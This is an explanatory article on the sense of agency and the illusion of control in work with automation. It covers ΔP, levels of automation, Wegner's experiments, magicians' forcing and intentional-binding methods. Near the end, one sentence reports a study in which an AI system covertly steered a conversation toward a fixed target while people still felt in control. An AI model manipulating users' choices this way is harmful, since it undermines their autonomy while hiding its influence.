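# Sense of agency and the illusion of control when working with automation

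## Feeling in control and being in control

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People who work with automated machines have this experience too, although the machine does part of the causing. Suppose air traffic control gives a new heading to a pilot who is supervising an autopilot in cruise. She dials it in and presses the button that engages it, and the aircraft turns while her hands lie in her lap. Her actual control depends on whether the aircraft would have turned if she had not pressed the button. Her feeling of agency is the extent to which the turn felt, as it happened, like something she was doing. Her judgement of agency is the considered answer she would give if a colleague asked her afterwards who had turned the aircraft. In most of daily life these three agree closely enough that nobody needs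 separate words for them, but automation can make them differ.

### Actual control

A person's actual control over an outcome is how much that outcome would have differed had they acted differently. It does not depend on their effort, intention or experience. A person can control one outcome and not another, so a claim about control is incomplete unless the outcome is specified. The pilot had nearly complete control over whether the aircraft turned and where it ended up pointing, but almost none over its second-to-second angle of bank, which the autopilot set.

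An account of control also has to specify what the person could have done instead. The pilot could have disconnected the autopilot at any moment and steered the aircraft herself, so she had some control even while she did nothing. How much this unused control is worth depends on whether she would have noticed a reason to step in, and in time. A supervisor who can override a machine but would never spot a fault before it did damage has much less control than she appears to have.

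Nobody can watch the same moment twice, once with the act and once without it. Researchers compare many occasions instead, and their usual index is the contingency between act and outcome, written ΔP (delta P). It is the probability of the outcome when the person acts minus its probability when the person does not:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a lamp lights 75 per cent of the times someone presses a switch and 25 per cent of the times they don't, then ΔP = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

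A ΔP of 1 means that the outcome always follows the act and never occurs without it. A negative ΔP means that the act makes the outcome less likely. A ΔP of zero means that acting makes no difference to how often the outcome occurs, which can be true of a lamp that lights nine times in ten or one that hardly ever lights. People's estimates of their control nevertheless rise when the outcome is frequent, even if ΔP stays the same, which psychologists call the outcome-density effect.

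ΔP is a good stand-in for the counterfactual only if the occasions with and without the act are otherwise alike. An experimenter can ensure this in a laboratory, but on a flight deck the condition can easily fail. Suppose a pilot takes over from the autopilot only in bad weather. Her landings will be rougher on average than the autopilot's, so a ΔP calculated from the logbook will make her takeovers appear to cause rough landings, even though the autopilot might have done worse in the same weather.

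### The feeling and the judgement

Synofzik and co-workers introduced the division of the sense of agency into two levels in a 2008 paper, and *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) restates it. The feeling of agency automatically registers whether one is the agent and requires no concepts. The judgement of agency is a belief about who initiated the movement. It usually starts from the feeling but also draws on the person's knowledge of the situation, their general convictions and social norms. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the feeling more loosely as a "background buzz of control" that accompanies voluntary actions while one is thinking about something else.

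The two levels can differ for the same event. In Moore's example, a person alone in a room does something that has an unexpected result. Because the result is unexpected, it does not feel like their own doing, but they conclude that they must have caused it because nobody else was there. The pilot may likewise have no feeling of turning the aircraft but still answer, correctly, that she turned it, because she remembers pressing the button. The opposite can happen to a child at an arcade machine that is playing its demonstration loop. While the figure on the screen happens to go where the child pushes the joystick, the child may well feel that they are steering it, until somebody points out that nobody has put in a coin.

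A control rating, in which a person rates on a scale how much control they had, is a judgement, even if a feeling influenced it. Moore notes that people are only minimally aware of their agency while they act, which makes the feeling hard to ask about. Many researchers have turned to indirect signs of it, especially intentional binding, in which a voluntary act and its effect seem closer in time than they are.

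Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, questions whether there is a distinct feeling of agency to measure. He contrasts the common view, that the brain's control of movement produces a distinctive experience of agency, with a simpler one, that this control runs mostly outside consciousness and has no special experience attached to it. He argues that experimenters have not shown their results to be more probable on the first view than on the second. If he is right, "feeling of agency" refers to something researchers infer from behaviour rather than something people experience. Researchers could still distinguish quick, automatic processing from a considered answer, but they could no longer assume that an indirect measure reveals how anything felt.

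Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, distinguish a narrow sense of agency, for the movements of one's own body, from a broad one, for events in the environment, and they hold that most studies have neglected the difference. When the pilot presses the button, the movement of her finger is entirely her own, even with an autopilot, but the turn of the aircraft is an event in the environment. Research on automation is almost entirely about the broad sense, and a person can have the narrow sense in full while the broad one is slight or mistaken.

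### Four combinations and two errors

Felt control here includes both the feeling and the judgement. Felt control and actual control can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | High felt control | Low felt control |
|---|---|---|
| **High actual control** | Steering a bicycle along an empty path | A standing order that pays the rent every month until the tenant cancels it |
| **Low actual control** | Pressing a button at a pedestrian crossing where a timer changes the lights | Sitting in row 23 while the aircraft lands |

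The cyclist and the passenger feel as much control as they have, but the tenant mistakenly feels less. She set up the payment and could stop it this afternoon, yet the money seems to leave her account by itself. A supervising pilot makes the same mistake when she orders a turn and then says that "the autopilot did it".

The pedestrian feels more control than they have, an error psychologists call the illusion of control. Moore cites a survey of crossings in New York where most of the buttons did nothing, and he gives door-close buttons in lifts and many office thermostats as further examples. People keep believing in such buttons because the lights change after they press, although the lights would have changed anyway. To discover that the button does nothing, a person would have to stand at the same crossing on other days without pressing and compare the waits. That would provide the second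 term of ΔP, but hardly anybody does it.

Moore's other case comes from the 1960s, when the sociologist Henslin spent some weeks among cab drivers in St. Louis who played craps, a gambling game with dice. He saw that they threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Moore takes this as a sign that the drivers felt they could control the dice. They may have, but the way they threw could also have been habit or ritual, and the throws alone do not show what the drivers would have said if Henslin had asked how much control they had over the result.

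Moore treats these lapses as more than defects. The workings of most modern technology are hidden from its users. Someone who taps a key and sees a letter appear knows almost nothing about the steps in between, yet correctly feels in control of the typing. If people felt in control only when they could see the whole causal chain, their sense of agency would be useless with machines. Keyboards are usable because people readily feel responsible for effects whose mechanism they cannot see, but the same readiness lets them believe that a button works when it does nothing.

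A judgment that falls in one of the table's two correct cells is no evidence that a person's sense of agency is reliable. Someone who feels in control of everything, for example, will be right about the bicycle. Felt control indicates actual control only if the two rise and fall together across different cases.

### Levels of automation, assistance and delegation

Automation comes in degrees, and the standard scale for describing them comes from a 1978 report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan and Verplank did not believe a fully autonomous vehicle was within reach, so they asked how a person and a computer might divide the work. Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At the next levels the computer offers a set of options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At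 level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human.

The levels are based on a breakdown of the task into steps. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, the original table ran to three pages and showed, for each level, which party requests the options, gets them, selects an action, approves it, starts it and tells the other what happened. Later writers usually reprint only the list of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restored some of this detail by distinguishing four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

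For the study of agency, it is enough to define the level of automation as how many stages of a task the machine performs. The stages are detecting that the task needs doing, deciding what to do, triggering the action and carrying it out. In the pilot's case, the controller on the ground detected the need and decided on the heading, the pilot dialled it in and triggered the turn, and the autopilot flew it. If the autopilot had also spotted the conflicting traffic and proposed the heading, the level would have been higher, even though the pilot would have made the same finger movement.

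A higher level of automation does not necessarily mean that the person has less actual control, and Johnson and colleagues give a good reason why. A machine that only lists the options sits near the bottom of the scale. But if it filters the list and the person cannot learn the options any other way, it may determine the outcome more than a higher-level machine that acts by itself on a choice the person made freely. Similarly, a person who approves each suggestion at level 5 fully controls whether anything happens but may have very little control over what the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank also drew up their table for "a single elemental decisive step", so a person can closely direct a whole job even when one step of it is at level 10. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

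Counting the stages also leaves out how the person's movement and the machine's contribution fit together. Some machines assist a movement while the person is making it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) gives the example of software that smooths the path of a mouse pointer or snaps it to the nearest target. The hand still drives the pointer throughout, and the software corrects it. In delegation, the person gives a goal or an instruction, and the system chooses and performs the steps. Engineers make a related distinction between shared control, where human and machine work on the same task at the same time, and traded control, where one hands the task over to the other. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses the choice between them for cars.

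Delegation to machines predates current AI systems. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were building a remote manipulator that could take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator recorded the commands once and could then run them all with a single button. After each half-turn, the arm pulled on the nut. If it met resistance, it gripped and turned again; if not, it carried the nut away. The operator who pressed the button had nearly complete control over whether the nut came off, but no control at that moment over how many turns it took. Assisted movement lets a person continually see small matches between what their hand does and what the screen shows, whereas delegation may involve one press and then a long wait. Any sense of agency during delegation must therefore rest on other things, such as remembering the instruction and recognising the result as the one they wanted.

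### Who needs to know

Limerick and colleagues quote one of Shneiderman's principles for interface design, that an interface should "support an internal locus of control", because users strongly want to sense that they are in charge and that the system responds to them. Since the principle concerns users' experience, a designer could satisfy it by giving them real influence over the result or, as with the crossing button, by just giving them something to press. User satisfaction alone doesn't show which the designer has done.

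By the early 1980s, automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", as the National Research Council put it in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983). Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined the practice of automating routine work and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. When such a system fails, accident investigators have to establish what the operator could have changed, partly from the operator's own account. But the operator may have felt like a bystander despite having the means to prevent the accident, or felt in command of a process they could no longer change.

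People who study human influence over AI also rely on participants' own accounts of how much control they had, often with less to check them against than in aviation, where a flight recorder shows which switch moved and when. Someone may ask an AI system for a report, read it, request two changes, approve the result, and sincerely say in a survey that they directed the work. Their actual control depends on how different the report would have been if someone else had directed it, or if they had requested no changes, but they have normally seen only one version.

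## How people come to feel that they caused something

People almost never see what would have happened if they had acted differently, so their sense of agency must rest on other evidence. Some psychologists think this evidence comes from the brain's control of movement, while others think it comes from the situation and what the person was thinking at the time. *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency* (Moore, Tang and Cioffi, 2020) describes these as competing views that researchers increasingly combine.

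### Predicting a movement and checking the result

The comparator model belongs to the first camp. When someone moves a computer mouse, the brain sends a command to the muscles. It also uses a copy of that command, the efference copy, to predict what the hand will feel and where the pointer will go. It then subtracts the prediction from what the senses pick up:

prediction error = sensed result − predicted result

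Suppose a woman expects the pointer to travel 10 centimetres to the right and it travels 10.1. The error is no larger than usual, and the movement feels like hers. If the pointer also climbs 4 centimetres up the screen, the error is large and she is likely to feel that something else is moving it. Her brain also uses the error to correct the movement and improve its next prediction, so a machine that behaves oddly but consistently should feel more controllable with practice.

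Sensations that match the prediction feel weaker, which is one reason people cannot easily tickle themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, people moved one hand to stroke the palm of the other through a pair of robotic arms. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) reports that the stroke felt more intense the further its timing or path departed from the movement. That experiment measured the strength of a sensation rather than agency. Earlier work by Toida and colleagues bears more closely on agency. When they delayed a sound that accompanied a voluntary movement, people felt less that they had caused it.

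A mismatch does not always have this effect. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, describe a 1963 experiment in which Nielson asked people to draw a line while watching what they believed was their own gloved hand in a viewing box. They were actually seeing the experimenter's hand, reflected in a mirror. When it strayed to the right, they moved their own hand to the left to compensate. Their brains must therefore have registered the error, but they still took the hand they saw for their own.

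The model also does not easily explain why agency should feel like anything. A perfect match gives an error of zero, so the comparator has no output when the person is most in control. Something else has to turn the absence of an error into an experience of having acted. The model suits bodily movements better than remote events, too. A pilot's brain can predict the click of an autopilot button precisely, but the turn of the aircraft only roughly.

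### Inferring authorship from a thought

In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they caused an event when they had a thought about it shortly beforehand (priority), the event fitted the thought (consistency), and they can see no other likely cause (exclusivity). Aarts et al. (2005) reason that nobody can observe the causal connection between their own action and its effect, so the feeling of having caused something must always be an inference. On this view, a person could feel that they caused an event they had no part in, provided they had the right thought at the right time.

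Wegner and Wheatley tried to produce such a case in their 1999 "I Spy" experiment. A student and a confederate, who posed as another student, sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty toys and stopped it every half minute or so, when the student heard music. The student also heard words over headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four occasions the confederate followed secret instructions and forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. After each stop the student marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

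*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) reports that students gave the forced stops an average rating of 44 when they had heard the word 30 seconds earlier and 60 when they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. When the confederate let them stop where they liked, the average was 56. Hearing the word 5 seconds before a forced stop therefore raised its rating to about the level of a stop the students made themselves.

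The evidence is thinner than its fame suggests. The confederate could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating at each delay, and only eight gave one at all four. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a toy's name drew students towards it. On free stops, students ended up about as far from a toy they had just heard named as from one they had not (7.6 centimetres on average, against 7.8), which suggests that they had not helped with the forced stops. But many said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the named toys. A student who was looking for the swan, with fingers on a moving board, may have felt that they had helped to make a movement that ended where they wanted. They would have overestimated their share in the movement, which is a smaller error than feeling that a thought alone had moved the cursor.

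In the "helping hands" experiments, Wegner and colleagues had a helper make the movements alone. The participant stood before a mirror, arms hidden under a smock, while the helper stood behind and reached forward so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's own would be. The helper then followed a series of instructions heard over headphones, such as waving hello with the right hand. In the first experiment, 16 participants heard the instructions too and 17 heard nothing. Participants rated how much they had controlled and willed the movements on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Those who heard the instructions averaged 3.00, and the others averaged 2.05.

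In the second experiment, with 137 students, ratings averaged 2.46 with matching instructions, 1.74 with no instructions and 1.77 with wrong instructions. So the match raised the ratings, not just hearing a voice. The third experiment varied the timing. Ratings averaged 2.55 when participants heard the instructions three seconds before the helper did, and 1.71 when they heard them three seconds after, about the same as with silence (1.82). This is the pattern that priority predicts. But in the condition that repeated the first experiment, where participant and helper heard the instructions together, the average was only 2.02, barely above silence. The overall effect in the third experiment depends on pooling that condition with others.

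All these averages lie below the middle of the scale. The participants knew whose arms they were, and most reported little control over them. Wegner and colleagues also looked for a physical sign of felt control by snapping a rubber band on the helper's wrist before and after the movements. Only participants who had heard matching instructions still showed a strong skin response to the second snap. But the size of that response did not correlate with their control ratings, so it may reflect something other than felt control.

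Cioffi, Cocchini and colleagues (2017), in *Ageing and agency*, replicated the effect in two small samples. Among younger adults, matching instructions raised the average control rating from 1.39 to 3.36 in one experiment and from 1.25 to 3.22 in the other. Each participant received both matching and mismatching instructions, which makes it easier to guess what the experimenter expects. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different set-up. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, spectators of a basketball shooter were more likely to think they had influenced his success if they had thought positively about it beforehand.

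Wegner concluded from such results that the experience of willing an action is an illusion. Shepherd sees very little reason to accept this. The experiments show that the experience of acting is malleable, but so is vision, and nobody concludes from visual illusions that people generally see things that are not there. Even if Wegner's conclusion is wrong, this malleability matters for automation, because a preview that matches what happens next can make people feel more in control without giving them any more control.

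### Weighing several cues

Cue integration treats motor signals and knowledge of the situation as evidence on the same question: how far did I cause this? The formula comes from research on perception, for instance on how people combine sight and touch to judge the size of an object. Each cue gives an estimate *x*, and the estimate has a variance σ², which is a measure of how much it scatters from one occasion to the next. The combined estimate *A* is an average in which a cue counts for more the less it scatters:

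A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), and w₂ = 1 − w₁

Imagine someone using an unfamiliar, jerky pointing device while hidden software steers the pointer onto the target. Let 0 mean "I had nothing to do with it" and 1 "it was all me". The motor comparison suggests 0.2, but it is noisy, with a variance of 0.16. The good result suggests 0.9, with a variance of 0.04. The reliabilities (1/σ²) are then 6.25 and 25, which makes the weights 0.2 and 0.8:

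A = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

The person feels largely responsible for the hit, although the motor signal indicated otherwise. With a familiar mouse, the motor variance might be only 0.01. The weights would then swap, and the same help with the same result would produce a feeling of responsibility of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

Shepherd describes this kind of weighing as a way to produce an optimally accurate experience, but that holds only if each cue tracks the person's contribution. A hit is normally a fair sign that someone aimed well. When software guarantees the hit, it is no longer evidence of good aim, but a person who doesn't know about the software has no reason to stop relying on it. People who weigh cues in a way that works well with ordinary tools can therefore badly misjudge their own contribution when a tool assists them.

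The variances in the example are invented, and the account is hard to test without real ones. If researchers choose the weights after seeing the ratings, they can fit almost any result. Cioffi and colleagues looked for independent evidence by comparing age groups. The helping-hands effect was weaker in older adults, whose ratings rose only from 1.04 to 1.71 in the first experiment and from 1.03 to 1.76 in the second. In the second experiment, the older group was also better at counting their own heartbeats and at matching the position of one finger with the other with their eyes closed. They suggest that older people rely more on internal signals and so give outside cues less weight. This is a reasonable guess, but neither task measures how reliable a person's motor predictions are.

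People's sense of agency also depends on how easy it was to select the action, a cue available before the outcome occurs. Experimenters can vary this ease by flashing an arrow, too briefly for people to notice, just before a visible arrow shows which key to press. Selection is easier if the two arrows point the same way. Toida cites experiments by Sidarus and co-workers in which easier selection contributed to judgements of agency independently of how people monitored the outcome. Easy selection usually means that people know what they are doing, but a machine that highlights one option also makes that option easier to select. Its user may therefore feel more in control of a decision that the machine has largely made.

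### Choices that somebody else steered

Magicians have long relied on people's readiness to claim decisions that someone else steered. In forcing, a magician leads a spectator to a predetermined card while the spectator believes the choice was free. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, describe two techniques that steer the choice itself. In the Classic Force, the magician moves the cards so that the target reaches the spectator's fingers just as they pick one. Shalom and colleagues found that this worked 45 per cent of the time, and that people felt as free when it worked as when it did not. In the Visual Force, the magician riffles through the deck and shows one card slightly longer than the rest. Olson and colleagues found that 98 per cent of people picked that card, and that these people also reported a free choice.

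Pailhès and Kuhn tested the Criss-Cross force, in which the magician doesn't influence the spectator's choice, but the choice has no effect on the outcome. The spectator lifts off as much of the deck as they like and puts it on the table. The magician lays the remaining cards across it, pauses, lifts them off again and tells the spectator to take "their" card from the top of the pile underneath. That card was on top of the deck from the start, so it is the same wherever the spectator cuts.

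The researchers performed the trick on 30 people in a university cafeteria. For another 30, they swapped the piles so that people received the card they had really cut to. Before looking at the card, everyone rated their control over it from 0 to 100. The average across both groups was 46.8, and only two of the 30 people given the forced card realised what had happened. The data were 3.8 times as likely if felt control did not differ between the groups as if it did, which is moderate support for no difference. With groups this small, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation in either direction remained plausible.

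Magicians told Pailhès and Kuhn that the pause and the distraction during it were what made the trick work. But in a second experiment, leaving them out made no difference, and only four of 90 people saw through the trick. In a third, with numbers on the backs of the cards, only five of 30 did. Pailhès and Kuhn think people replace the odd procedure with the familiar one, in which you get the card you cut to. This is close to Wegner's account, since the spectators expect a certain result, appear to get it and see no other cause.

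The control ratings have a weakness, though, because many participants seem to have rated whether they could aim for a particular card, which neither group could do. When participants explained low ratings, they typically said that the experimenter had told them which card to take or that they could not see its face. Still, those who saw through the trick in the third experiment reported less control than those who did not.

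An event can also influence a choice that people believe they have already made. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) asked people to choose quickly from a set of options, then highlighted one at random. If people had really chosen beforehand, their choice should have matched the highlighted option only as often as chance predicts, or one time in five with five options. They reported a match more often than that when the highlighting came soon after they believed they had decided. A general habit of claiming the highlighted option would not depend on this timing. More likely, the highlighting influenced a choice that was not yet complete, and people then experienced the choice as having come first.

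Toida's preprint, dated September 2026, builds a theory on forcing, the magician's technique of steering a spectator's choice. It is one author's argument and contains no new experiment. Toida separates the question "did my action produce this effect?" from the question "did this choice come from me?", and argues that research on agency has concentrated on the first. Toida argues that forcing works because much of the spectator's agency is genuine. Spectators really do compare the cards, reach out and take one, which makes the part the magician controls more believable. Toida offers no measure of authorship over choices, but says the theory would be wrong if people's sense of authorship always fell in proportion to how strongly they had been steered, whatever the technique. Toida also cites a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI system used forcing techniques to steer a conversation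 towards a fixed target, and participants still reported fairly high agency.

### When a machine performs part of the act

The accounts agree about many everyday cases. They all predict a strong sense of agency when a machine immediately does what the user intended without drawing attention to itself. Their predictions differ when the movement, the thought and the result no longer match.

| What the machine does | Comparator model | Apparent mental causation | Cue integration |
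|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly makes small corrections that improve the user's aim | No loss of agency while the error stays within its usual range | No loss, because the user sees no rival cause | A gain, if the good result carries enough weight |
| Makes the same corrections after telling the user about them | No further change | A loss, because the machine is now a rival cause | A loss that depends on the weight of this knowledge |
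| Delivers the intended result after an irregular delay | A loss, because the timing defies prediction | Little loss while the thought is still fresh | A large loss only if timing carries much weight |
| Announces an action and performs it while the user keeps still | No agency, because there was no motor command | Some agency, because the preview fits the event | Some agency, if the preview carries enough weight |

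The helping-hands experiments resemble the last case, with a person in place of the machine. The raised ratings favour Wegner's account over the comparator model, but they were still low, as expected if the missing motor signal also mattered. *Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment* reports a similar result in virtual reality. Two people shared one virtual body, and each controlled one of its arms. They felt more agency over the partner's arm when they shared the partner's goal or could see that goal than when it was hidden. An automated system that displays its next move might similarly make its user feel more in control without giving them any way to change the move.

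In another task that Wegner and colleagues describe, participants tried to stop a square moving across a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. They credited themselves more often when the experimenters had primed them with the stopping position beforehand. Because the computer could also have stopped the square, it was unclear who had, and the prime helped participants decide that they had done it themselves.

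Telling users about corrections they had not noticed would separate the accounts most clearly, because it changes only what users know and leaves the movement and the result the same. A drop in control ratings would still not refute the comparator model, which is mainly about the feeling of agency. People can lower a rating just because they have learned that a machine was helping, even if the feeling has not changed.

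## Measuring agency by the perceived time between act and effect

*Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* also notes that people claim too much agency for actions with good outcomes, which can inflate their ratings of control. *Sense of agency and its disturbances* adds that people may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. Researchers who want to avoid such answers mostly use intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an act and its effect. Participants report only when an event happened or how long the interval lasted, and it is hard for them to tell which answer would make them look good.

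Limerick and colleagues give two further reasons why binding suits research on computers. A click and its effect usually fall within a second of each other, which is the range that binding experiments cover, and binding varies in strength. They describe an experiment by Coyle and co-workers in which people produced a beep by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, which carried a sensor. Binding was stronger when they tapped their arm. A yes-or-no question about who caused the beep could hardly have revealed a difference, since the participants caused the beep in both cases.

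The method is called implicit because nobody mentions agency to the participant. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) warn in *The sense of agency in near and far space* that this doesn't mean binding measures an implicit kind of agency, such as the feeling of agency.

### The clock experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) named the effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. They used a clock method that Wilhelm Wundt devised in the nineteenth century to study attention, and that Benjamin Libet adapted in the 1980s to time people's intentions to move. Nine participants each watched an on-screen clock whose hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. Its face was marked 5, 10, 15 and so on, like an ordinary clock.

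In the simplest block of trials, the participant started the clock hand, let it complete at least one turn, and then pressed a key whenever they liked. The hand kept moving for another 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before stopping, so its final position didn't reveal where it had been at the press. The participant then typed in that earlier position. One minute mark on this clock lasts about 43 milliseconds (2,560 ÷ 60), so someone who pressed when the hand was at 20 and reported 21 had judged the press to be about 43 milliseconds later than it was, an error of +43.

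That was a baseline block, because the press had no effect. In another baseline block, the participant did nothing and judged when a tone sounded. In the next blocks, the press produced the tone 250 milliseconds later. Participants judged the time of the press in one of these blocks and the time of the tone in another. Each block had 40 trials.

For comparison, the researchers made the participant's right hand twitch involuntarily, using a pulse from a magnetic coil held over the part of the brain that controls movement. The same tone followed 250 milliseconds later. Because the coil also clicks, they ran other blocks with it 7 centimetres further back, where it clicked without causing a twitch. The twitch and the click each had a baseline block too. The table gives the average errors in milliseconds, with a plus sign for judgements that were too late.

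| Sequence | Event judged | Error when it occurred alone | Error in the sequence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press, then tone | Press | +6 | +21 | +15 |
| | Tone | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Twitch, then tone | Twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 |
| | Tone | +15 | +46 | +31 |
| Click, then tone | Click | +32 | +25 | −7 |
| | Tone | +15 | +7 | −8 |

When people pressed the key themselves, they perceived the press as later and the tone as earlier, so the interval between them seemed shorter. When a twitch preceded the tone, the interval seemed longer. When a click preceded the tone, the perceived times of both hardly changed.

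Action binding is the shift of the act towards its effect, and outcome binding is the shift of the effect towards the act. With both defined so that a positive number means attraction:

action binding = error for the act when an effect follows − error for the act alone

outcome binding = error for the effect alone − error for the effect when an act causes it

For the key press, action binding is 21 − 6 = 15 milliseconds and outcome binding is 15 − (−31) = 46 milliseconds. The total is 61 milliseconds, or about one and a half times the gap between minute marks on the clock. For the twitch, the same calculation gives −27 milliseconds for action binding and −31 for outcome binding, a total of −58.

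The subtraction removes errors unrelated to agency if they are the same in both blocks. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, point out that people remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and that a key press usually lasts more than 200 milliseconds, so one person may time its start and another its end.

A participant's judgements of one kind of event typically varied by 57 to 89 milliseconds from trial to trial, more than any of the shifts in the table. Binding is therefore measured as an average over many trials and cannot be used to tell whether someone felt in control on a particular occasion. The sample was also small, at nine people. If the type of event made no difference, a crossover pattern this marked would arise by chance in about two of every hundred experiments.

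Haggard and colleagues checked whether people moved more sluggishly when they expected a tone, which would have made the press seem later. Recordings from the finger muscle showed no sign of this. But besides being unintended, a twitch is sudden and unpredictable, and Haggard and colleagues suggested that surprise might make the twitch and the tone seem further apart in time. Other researchers attribute binding to perceived causality or to attention.

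In *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action*, Tsakiris and Haggard found the same pattern with a bodily effect, a magnetically produced twitch of the right index finger. Participants perceived the twitch as earlier when it followed a voluntary act, and they perceived the act as later. Both shifts reversed when a passive movement replaced the voluntary act.

In a second experiment with 12 students, Haggard and colleagues varied the delay and measured only outcome binding. When every trial in a block had the same delay, binding was 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 at 450 and 11 at 650. When the three delays came in random order, binding was 32, −4 and −16 milliseconds. Binding was therefore weaker when the tone came later and when people could not predict the delay.

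With a constant delay of 250 milliseconds, these students showed twice the outcome binding of the first group (97 against 46). *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2021) found more binding with faster clocks, but no significant effect from the number of markings or the length of the hand. So if binding is 60 milliseconds in one laboratory and 30 in another, the difference is not evidence that participants in the first laboratory felt more agency.

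The effect of delay limits what researchers can study. An autopilot takes many seconds to complete a turn, although its button clicks immediately. Limerick and colleagues cite work suggesting that binding may extend to longer intervals, but they doubt that binding is the best measure for slow interactions.

### Asking for the interval directly

People cannot easily watch a clock hand and a flight display at the same time, so Muth and co-workers had participants time events by listening to a sequence of letters instead. Many studies of automation use a simpler method, interval estimation, in which participants say how many milliseconds passed between the act and its effect.

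An experiment that Kong and colleagues describe shows how a trial runs. A participant in a virtual-reality headset presses a button, and a light bulb comes on 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds later. The participant then moves a slider, which runs from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds, to the length the interval seemed to have. On other trials the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down onto the button. Binding is the difference between the two estimates:

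binding = estimate after a passive movement − estimate after a voluntary act

If someone puts a 450-millisecond interval at 400 after the experimenter's push and at 350 after their own press, binding is 50 milliseconds.

In interval reproduction, participants hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. They don't have to think in milliseconds, but the time they produce includes the time it takes to start and end the press. How they respond may also affect the result. In an experiment on time perception that Kong and colleagues cite, people reproduced intervals as longer when the stimuli appeared near both their hands, and this effect shrank when they responded with one hand instead of two.

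Both methods give a single number, so they cannot separate action binding from outcome binding. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) describes a study by Moore and Haggard in which this limitation would have mattered. Participants watched the clock and judged when they pressed a key. The press produced a tone on 75 per cent of trials in one condition and on 50 per cent in the other. Even on trials without a tone, people judged the press to be later in the 75 per cent condition, which must have been because they expected a tone. In the 50 per cent condition, they judged the press to be later when the tone came than when it did not, so the tone changed the perceived time of a press they had already made. Action binding thus involved both prediction and inference after the event. Interval estimation could not have shown the effect of prediction alone, because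 without a tone there is no interval to estimate.

The clock and interval estimates may not measure the same thing. Siebertz and Jansen used both methods and expected people who showed strong binding on one to show it on the other. According to Han and colleagues, Siebertz and Jansen found moderate evidence of no correlation, and the clock gave more reliable scores. Han and colleagues suggest that judging when an event happened may differ from judging how long an interval lasted. If so, results from interval estimates may not hold with the clock.

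### Why a baseline is necessary

Some researchers measure binding by subtracting the estimated interval from the real one. But people misjudge short intervals whether or not they have acted. An estimate of 300 milliseconds for a 400-millisecond interval shows no binding if the person would also have estimated 300 after a passive movement.

In the 2002 figures, people placed a twitch 83 milliseconds late and a tone 15 milliseconds late when each occurred alone. From these baselines, one would expect them to perceive a 250-millisecond interval between the two as 182 milliseconds. When the tone followed the twitch, they placed the twitch 56 milliseconds late and the tone 46 milliseconds late, so they perceived the interval as 240 milliseconds. This was slightly shorter than the actual interval but 58 milliseconds longer than expected from the baselines.

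Comparisons between two situations need a baseline in each. In 2024, Mariano and co-workers reported that binding was stronger when a button lit a bulb about 35 centimetres away than when the bulb was about 70 centimetres away. They relied on estimates after voluntary presses, which were shorter for the near bulb at a delay of 200 milliseconds. Kong and colleagues object that distance might alter the perception of time in general, and that the test should have been a difference between two differences:

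effect of distance = (passive − voluntary, near) − (passive − voluntary, far)

They could not obtain the raw data, so they estimated this effect from a published graph, at about 6 milliseconds with a standard error of 8. They made a similar calculation for an online experiment by Jenkins and Obhi, whose baseline was an event that the participant did not cause, and found 7 milliseconds with a standard error of 6. Neither result settles whether distance affects binding. In Kong and colleagues' own data, nearby intervals seemed shorter even when the participant had not moved, although the difference was only just significant.

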